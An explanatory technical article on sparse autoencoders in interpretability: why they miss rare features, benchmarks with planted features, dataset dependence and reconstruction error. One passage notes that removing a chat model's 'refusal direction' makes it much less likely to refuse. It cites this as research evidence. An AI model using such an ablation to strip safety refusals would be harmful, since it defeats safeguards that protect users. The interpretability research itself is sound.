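# The limits of sparse autoencoders: missed features, dead latents and partial coverage of a model

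## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for one to be complete?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each snapshot of that activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction has a meaning that a person can name, such as "French text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", so the sum describes in readable terms what the model represents at that moment. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs.

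The method became popular in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied it to two small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied it to a one-layer language model. Within a year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) could survey 138 studies on language alone.

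### Where the activations come from

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, built as a stack of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a prediction.

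The numbers at any such point are the model's activations, and an SAE reads them at one fixed place, its site. The usual sites in each layer are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three in every layer of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, 78 sites) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, 126 sites). An attention or MLP output holds only what one block contributed, while the residual stream holds the sum of everything written to it so far. The residual stream also carries information from earlier layers to later ones, so an error there does more damage.

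### Features as directions, and too many of them

Most neurons don't have a single meaning, which makes it hard to interpret a model by reading them one at a time. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about why this happens and how to get around it.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each meaningful property of its input, each feature, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation $x$ is then a sum

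$$x = a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + \dots$$

where $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present. The model may compute $a_j$ from the text in a very complicated way. Only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, has to be linear.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $n$ dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and an active feature then looks a little like several others. This interference is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are absent on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two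 most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, which worked because a nonlinear step at the output filtered out small amounts of interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "superposition" only for cases where features overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a set tolerance. An SAE is an attempt to build such a decoder without knowing the features in advance.

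### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ fixes what latent $i$ responds to, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The columns together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ keeps the latent values from going negative and, with the right training, leaves most of them at zero. Training adjusts the weights over billions of activations to reduce a loss of the form

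$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two.

The main designs differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged, sets the rest to zero, and penalises the number of active latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists about a dozen designs, many of them variations on these.

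With an L1 penalty, the SAE could bring the penalty near zero without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

Nothing in the loss refers to features. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering the structure that generated the activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is a proxy, and that they have no principled way to tell whether they balanced its two terms correctly.

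### Three latents in two dimensions

An example adapted from Shi and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. A model has two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, whose directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart. A points along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose training has gone perfectly and the SAE has three latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns are exactly these directions, with all biases at zero and a ReLU for $\sigma$. To encode an activation, the SAE takes its dot product with each direction and sets negative results to zero. To reconstruct the activation, it adds up the directions, each weighted by its latent's value.

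| Features present | Activation | Latents 1, 2, 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| B at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| C at strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0 |
| A at 2 and B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

In the first row the three products are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference from the overlap, and the ReLU removes them. So three features fit into two dimensions without loss, as long as only one is active at a time. In the last row, A and B are active together. A lowers the product for B from 1 to exactly zero, so latent 2 stays inactive and the reconstruction leaves B out, even though the dictionary contains B's exact direction.

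A slower, iterative search would still find the right features from the activation, because two parts A and one part B is the only way to build (1.5, 0.87) from two of the three directions with positive weights. Bricken and colleagues considered such methods but chose the simple encoder, partly because a stronger solver might recover features that the model itself cannot read. In some cases, no method could recover the features. For example, if A, B and C are all present at equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is the same activation as when none of them is present.

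An L1 penalty would introduce an error even in the first row. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and only latent 1 active at value $a$, the loss is $(2 - a)^2 + 0.4a$, which is smallest at $a = 1.8$, below the feature's true value of 2. This bias, known as shrinkage, is one reason researchers moved to TopK and JumpReLU, which more cleanly separate which latents fire from how strongly they fire.

### How researchers score a dictionary

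Width and L0 recur in nearly every paper on sparse autoencoders. Width is the number of latents, $M$, which the researcher picks before training. Lieberum and colleagues used widths from about 16,000 to about a million, and Templeton and colleagues went up to 34 million. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. If the four rows above were the whole dataset, the width would be 3, L0 would be 1, and the FVU would be 0.75 / 14.25, or about 5%. Even with this low FVU, the SAE misses one of the five feature occurrences in those rows. On Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 and at least 65% of the variance explained, which is an FVU of up to 35%.

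Splice loss, which Lieberum and colleagues call "delta LM loss", measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation at a site and the remaining layers run on it. In the Gemma 2 models, FVU was roughly the same at all three kinds of site, but splice loss was consistently higher in the residual stream. The researchers conjecture that a large error in one block's output adds only a small error to the residual stream, whereas a large error in the residual stream itself affects everything downstream.

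None of the four metrics counts features. Shi and colleagues describe the limits of each. L0 does not show whether the number of active latents matches the real sparsity of the data, FVU does not show whether the reconstructed directions matter to the model's behaviour, and splice loss does not show which behaviour depends on the part the reconstruction leaves out.

### A latent is not a feature

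A latent is a unit that the SAE learns, and researchers have to test whether it matches any feature of the model. Cunningham and colleagues used one symbol for the unknown directions in the network and another for the learned ones. Much of the early literature used "feature" for both, so Templeton and colleagues write of SAEs with 34 million features. Lieberum and colleagues called the learned units "latents" to avoid this confusion, and they note that many of the 30 million or more latents in their release probably overlap.

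An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly without having a latent for each of the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to reconstruct a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE because it uses one latent per coloured shape instead of two, which halves the L0. This SAE could reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly without having a latent for "blue".

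### Three meanings of "complete"

The most natural meaning of "complete" is that every feature at the site has a latent. Cunningham and colleagues' stated goal is for each true direction in the network to have a dictionary direction close to it. Leask and colleagues also use "complete" in this sense. They require what they call canonical units to be complete, unique and atomic, where atomic means that the units don't break down into smaller ones. The nine-latent dictionary is incomplete because "blue" and "square" have no latents of their own. A dictionary that held only the three colours would also be incomplete.

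The converse requirement is that every latent stands for one feature. The colours-only dictionary meets it. The six-latent dictionary would fail it if it had a seventh latent for "blue square", even though all six features would still have their latents. In real dictionaries, some latents also fail because they never fire (dead latents), and others because they cover only part of a feature that a smaller dictionary represented with one latent (splitting). In both cases, the dictionary has captured less of the model than its width suggests.

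Completeness could also mean covering the whole model, with a dictionary at every site. Templeton and colleagues studied a single site, the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and even a flawless dictionary there would miss whatever the model computes in later layers. Covering every site separately, as Lieberum and colleagues did for two models, may not be enough either. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features are "smeared" across layers, with each layer supplying a part, and a dictionary at one site has access only to what has reached that site.

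### No agreed count

Nobody knows how many features there are to find, so we can't measure how complete a dictionary is in the first sense. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the number for Claude 3 Sonnet and no way to tell when they had found every feature. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, even at the one layer they studied.

It isn't certain that a model has a definite number of features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and committed to none, though they wrote with one in mind, roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle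 in two dimensions, which could count as one feature, two or seven.

The strongest recent argument that a model has a definite number of features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed and well-behaved set, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. From this they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. If the assumption holds for real models, the number of features is a fact about the model. Peng and colleagues still describe that number as unknown and probably very large, so nobody can yet say what percentage of a real language model's features a dictionary has found. Researchers can instead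 take a feature they already know from other evidence and check whether any latent matches it.

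## Which features do sparse autoencoders miss, and how is that known?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about London with the latents in their sparse autoencoders. The model could list every borough when asked, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest of their three dictionaries, which had 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

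### The search for named concepts

To search for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to. Finally, a human rater judged whether any description gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent fires on. A description that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

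The 60% is a rough estimate, because this procedure can err in both directions. A borough's latent would count as missing if it ranked sixth on the prompt or if its automatic description was poor, while a latent for one part of a borough would count as a success. The model may also have information about a borough without having a separate direction for it at the middle layer, where the researchers trained the dictionary.

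A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, one latent represents large cities that aren't capitals and another represents places in New York state. Together they pick out New York City, even if no latent is devoted to it. So the search shows which concepts lack a dedicated latent, but not how many of those are missing from the reconstruction.

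### How common a concept has to be

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues repeated the search with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The counts are imperfect, since "lead" is also a verb, but almost all the elements that appear frequently in the text had a latent, and those that rarely appear did not.

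In all four groups, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a similar threshold, a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. Live latents were those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million of them, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, width grew 32-fold but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold, and the threshold followed the number of live latents rather than the width.

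If the relationship holds at larger scales, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues reason that training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features, if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each one.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the SAEs missed rare concepts because those concepts were rare in the SAEs' training data or because they were rare in the model's. They had trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a word that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The model itself may represent rare concepts less distinctly.

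### Why rare features lose

The training loss gives a simple reason to expect a frequency threshold. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, and overlaps little with the other active features. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the reconstruction on those tokens lacks a vector of length $a$, which adds $a^2$ to the squared error. Averaged over all tokens, the cost of leaving the feature out is

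$$p \cdot a^2$$

and a latent pointing in the right direction removes it. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ reduces the saving slightly, to $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$ for a feature stronger than $\lambda/2$, but the saving is still proportional to $p$. A latent that seldom fires seldom incurs the penalty, so the penalty alone is no reason to drop rare features. They lose because the number of latents is limited, and the loss falls furthest when latents go to the features with the largest $p \cdot a^2$.

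Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Feature | Share of tokens, p | Strength, a | Error a latent removes, p·a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.09 |
| London | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Lewisham, a London borough | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 0.0000025 |

London and Lewisham are equally strong when present, but a latent for London removes a thousand times as much error. Lewisham would have to be about 32 times as strong for its latent to remove as much. Even a second latent for French text would be more useful than one for Lewisham. If it reduced the remaining loss on French text by just 1% of the 0.09, it would remove 0.0009, which is 360 times what a Lewisham latent would. Examples are also scarce, since a training run of a billion tokens would contain Lewisham only about 100 times.

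This argument explains why common features come first, but not why the threshold should be near one over the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the reason is Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection occurs about $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If features follow this law and are about equally strong, the rarest feature in a dictionary that held exactly the $N$ most common would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. In real dictionaries, the chance that a feature has a latent rises gradually with its frequency, along an S-shaped curve, instead of jumping at a sharp cutoff.

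### Models that play board games

A search for named concepts can only find concepts that somebody thinks to look for, and it relies on a judgement about what each latent means. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoided that judgement by using language models trained on board games, where a computer can check every answer. One model learned from 16 million human chess games and another from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves. Yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property, can read the position of the pieces from its activations. So the model represents the board, and a good dictionary should contain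 it.

The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, all on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. For chess, they listed 768 yes-or-no properties such as "white knight on f3", one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. They added strategic properties such as a pin, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. They scored each SAE in two ways.

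Their coverage score measures how well the best single latent detects each property. They score each latent by its F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the latent raises few false alarms and misses few cases. Coverage is the highest F1 for each property, averaged over all properties. Their board reconstruction score measures how well latents detect properties in combination. For each property, the researchers first use 1,000 games to find every latent that correctly indicates the property at least 95% of the time when it fires. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the property is present whenever any of these latents fires, and compare the predicted boards with the real ones.

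Comparing the coverage and board reconstruction scores is a way to test the New York City caveat. Suppose no latent stands for "white knight on f3", but ten latents each stand for a common arrangement of pieces that includes that knight. Coverage would be low because each latent activates on only some of the boards with the knight there, but board reconstruction could still be high.

Karvonen and colleagues found latents for single pieces on single squares, for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Many other latents only tracked surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens, and coverage varied a lot between strategic properties. Both scores improved when the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with one that gradually approaches a count of active latents, so at least some of what the ordinary SAEs missed could be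 recovered.

The result depends on the list of properties. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, since a model may divide up the board differently from a chess player. Board games also reveal little about rare features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that useful concepts in language tend to be rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

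### Planted features

Another approach uses artificial activations built from known directions instead of activations from a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values, which never happens with a real model.

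They tested four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction without the rest. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest decoder column. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

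In the more realistic of two experiments, the most common features fired on about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four sparse autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The figures are compatible because, with this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences and the rarest half account for less than 1%. A dictionary could leave out that rarest half and lose hardly any explained variance.

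In the other experiment, there were enough latents for every feature, and all features were equally common, so by the $p \cdot a^2$ argument a latent for any of them was about equally useful. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with only 3 of the 3,200. Neither rarity nor a shortage of latents can explain this. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for every activation leaves less room for other solutions that reconstruct equally well.

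It is debatable how far this carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be harder, because their planted features fire independently while real ones are correlated. But the test is harder than reality in one respect, because its features point in more similar directions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, estimate that this would be only about 0.15 even with a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

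Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own benchmark uses that lower figure and adds some of the structure of real data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and their frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when a general one such as "dog" does. Some features also tend to fire together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

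Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs, and none recovered the planted features perfectly. They matched each latent to the closest planted feature and scored it as a detector of that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so a simple classifier could read the information. Since the planted features are linear by construction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the errors come from the SAEs and their training rather than from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis.

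The score of 0.88 covers only the features that latents matched. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own. The benchmark also contains no very rare features. Its rarest are set to fire about once in 2,000 activations, or some 100,000 times in a training run, so it can't show what happens to a feature as rare as one for a London borough.

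Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a design called Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It explained the most variance of all the designs, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because Matching Pursuit was using the accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. This result supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder.

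It's too early to say which design misses least. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, and TopK again came first. At 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a planted feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best at matching features on the same benchmark, but they used a different measure and didn't include plain TopK. This disagreement suggests that training settings and the choice of measure affect the ranking.

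### How well a random dictionary scores

Real language models have no list of planted features to check against, so researchers usually judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found the model's features. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, as well as versions with one part frozen at random values. If the scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the partly frozen versions should do much worse.

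Three SAE variants each kept some weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The first fixed the decoder columns. The second fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires. The third let the decoder columns change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. The probing column shows how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept such as the language of a text; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latent values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

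| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability was also scored by having a language model describe each latent and testing how well the description predicted where the latent fired. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88. So a dictionary can come close to the usual scores without learning its directions freely. One reason may be that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a given concept by chance.

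Training still made a difference in both models. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, and don't claim that SAEs themselves have failed.

The frozen versions are also only partly random. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn to fire on a concept, and probing uses only the encoder's activations. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also change substantially, because it can have a component of 0.6 along a new direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts that component to about 0.3. This lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, which partly addresses the concern.

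Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In many settings, automated interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. But latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The interpretability scores don't reflect this difference. Tests with known answers can be better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs extracted considerably more chess structure from a trained model than from a random one.

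### Features missing from the training text

A concept can be rare in a dictionary's training text even if the model uses it often. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that this was true of refusing harmful requests in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier work by Arditi and others had traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in the residual stream. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing it from the model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. Refusal is therefore a good test case, because there is evidence from outside the SAE that the direction exists and matters.

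Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of this model, with the same settings, a width of 32,768 and 400 million tokens each. They used the Pile, a general collection of text, for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, for the other. The chat-trained SAE had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of its latents came closer to the refusal direction than a combination of 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The Pile latent most similar to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

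The usual scores barely reflected the problem. On chat data, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary 81%. Those figures alone would not give a reader reason to suspect that one of the dictionaries lacked a clean latent for refusal.

Kissane and colleagues connect the result to the frequency threshold. Harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, so a latent for them would add little to a dictionary of about 32,000 latents. The experiment also bears on the question Templeton and colleagues left open. The model stayed the same and only the SAE's training text changed, so the frequency of a concept in that text matters in its own right.

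The researchers also trained two SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which hasn't been through chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so for this feature the training text mattered more than the model. The evidence is narrow, though, because the experiments used one small model, one SAE for each combination of model and data, and only the older ReLU design.

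### Dictionaries for a single domain

The obvious remedy is to train the dictionary on text where the features of interest are common, which raises $p$ in $p \cdot a^2$ without adding latents. If Lewisham occurred once in 10,000 tokens instead of once in 10 million, its latent would be worth as much as London's in the earlier example.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, some 50 million tokens, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0 tested. They also left less linearly predictable error, a kind of error that may indicate missing features. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures. The Gemma Scope latents that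 the paper lists for comparison are mostly general, such as those for the words "often" and "get".

Some of this advantage is expected, because the comparison used medical text, which is what the medical dictionaries were trained on. About 183,000 of the examples come from a single collection of exam questions, so the SAEs may also have gained from the uniform format. O'Neill and colleagues overreach in concluding that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain needs. Korznikov and colleagues showed, using planted features, that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, and nobody has a full list of a model's medical features to check against.

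In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) adapted an existing general dictionary. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web collection. They then continued training the dictionary on this text. As a control, they continued training another copy on the whole web collection.

To test whether the adapted dictionary covered rarer concepts, researchers listed the ten output tokens each latent promotes most strongly and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The adapted dictionary covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This evidence is indirect, since a latent can promote a word without representing the concept. But the adapted dictionary also reconstructed activations better on physics text of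 a different kind from the seed, so it hadn't merely learned the style of the papers. Repeated training on the seed did cause that problem, improving results on similar text but worsening them elsewhere.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of $N$ tokens, and rare features barely affect an average. Their tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

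where $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $t$ sets how much the worst cases count. Take a batch of 100 tokens in which 99 have a loss of 1 and one, containing a rare feature, has a loss of 10. The average is 1.09. With $t = 1$ the tilted loss is about 5.4, and the one bad token carries 99% of the weight in the next update instead of 1%. In the physics experiment, more tilt led to latents for more of the rare tokens. The price was latents that respond more broadly and allow less precise control, and a slightly higher average error in a small test on children's stories. The researchers also warn that high values of $t$ can make training slow and unstable.

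In a practical test, the researchers tried to stop a small classifier from relying on gender when it sorted biographies into professors and nurses. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Switching off gender-related latents from the general dictionaries gave an accuracy of 76.0% on the group it classified least accurately, compared with 88.5% for dictionaries adapted to biographies. When the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

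All these methods require somebody to choose the domain in advance. Muhamed and colleagues note that poor seed data could lead to a dictionary that misses the relevant concepts or inherits the seed's biases, and nobody can write a seed for a feature they don't suspect exists. Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train one SAE and reuse it for any task, but now consider this much less likely. They propose either extremely wide dictionaries trained on diverse data or efficient ways to adapt a general dictionary to each new domain.

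## What is in the part of an activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct?

A wider dictionary captures rarer features, but some reconstruction error remains however wide it gets. For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on GPT-4's residual stream. A power law plus a constant fitted the autoencoders' errors substantially better than a plain power law, which falls towards zero as width grows.

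### The constant term

With $M$ for the width and $K$ for the number of latents active on each token, the fitted formula is

$$L(M,K) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln K \,-\, 0.017\ln M \,-\, 0.042\ln K\,\ln M} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln K}$$

Here $L$ is the FVU, measured after scaling every activation to length one. Width appears only in the first term. For $K = 128$ the formula comes to about $2.14\,M^{-0.22} + 0.177$, which gives these errors:

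| Width | Part that shrinks with width | Constant part | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 15.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 17.7% | 27.7% |
| 17 million | 5.4% | 17.7% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents. By this formula, the constant makes up about three-quarters of the error at that size. Each doubling of $K$, the number of latents allowed to fire, lowers the constant by only about 6%.

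The constant describes how error behaves over the widths that researchers can train. It can't be a strict mathematical limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct everything with one active latent per token. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation. The constant does suggest that activations contain something other than sparse features. Gao and colleagues mention other kinds of structure and, as an extreme case, plain noise.

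GPT-4's predictions depend on the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. Replacing the activations with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same result is more commonly reported on a scale where 0% is the loss after setting the residual stream to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on this scale, but even poor reconstructions score well because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage.

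### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector $x - \hat{x}$. They used published dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, skipping the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Then they fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

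Their first regression predicts the squared length of the error vector from the activation. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains, was between 70% and 95% across all the dictionaries. So a linear function of the activation can predict quite accurately how large an SAE's error will be on a given token.

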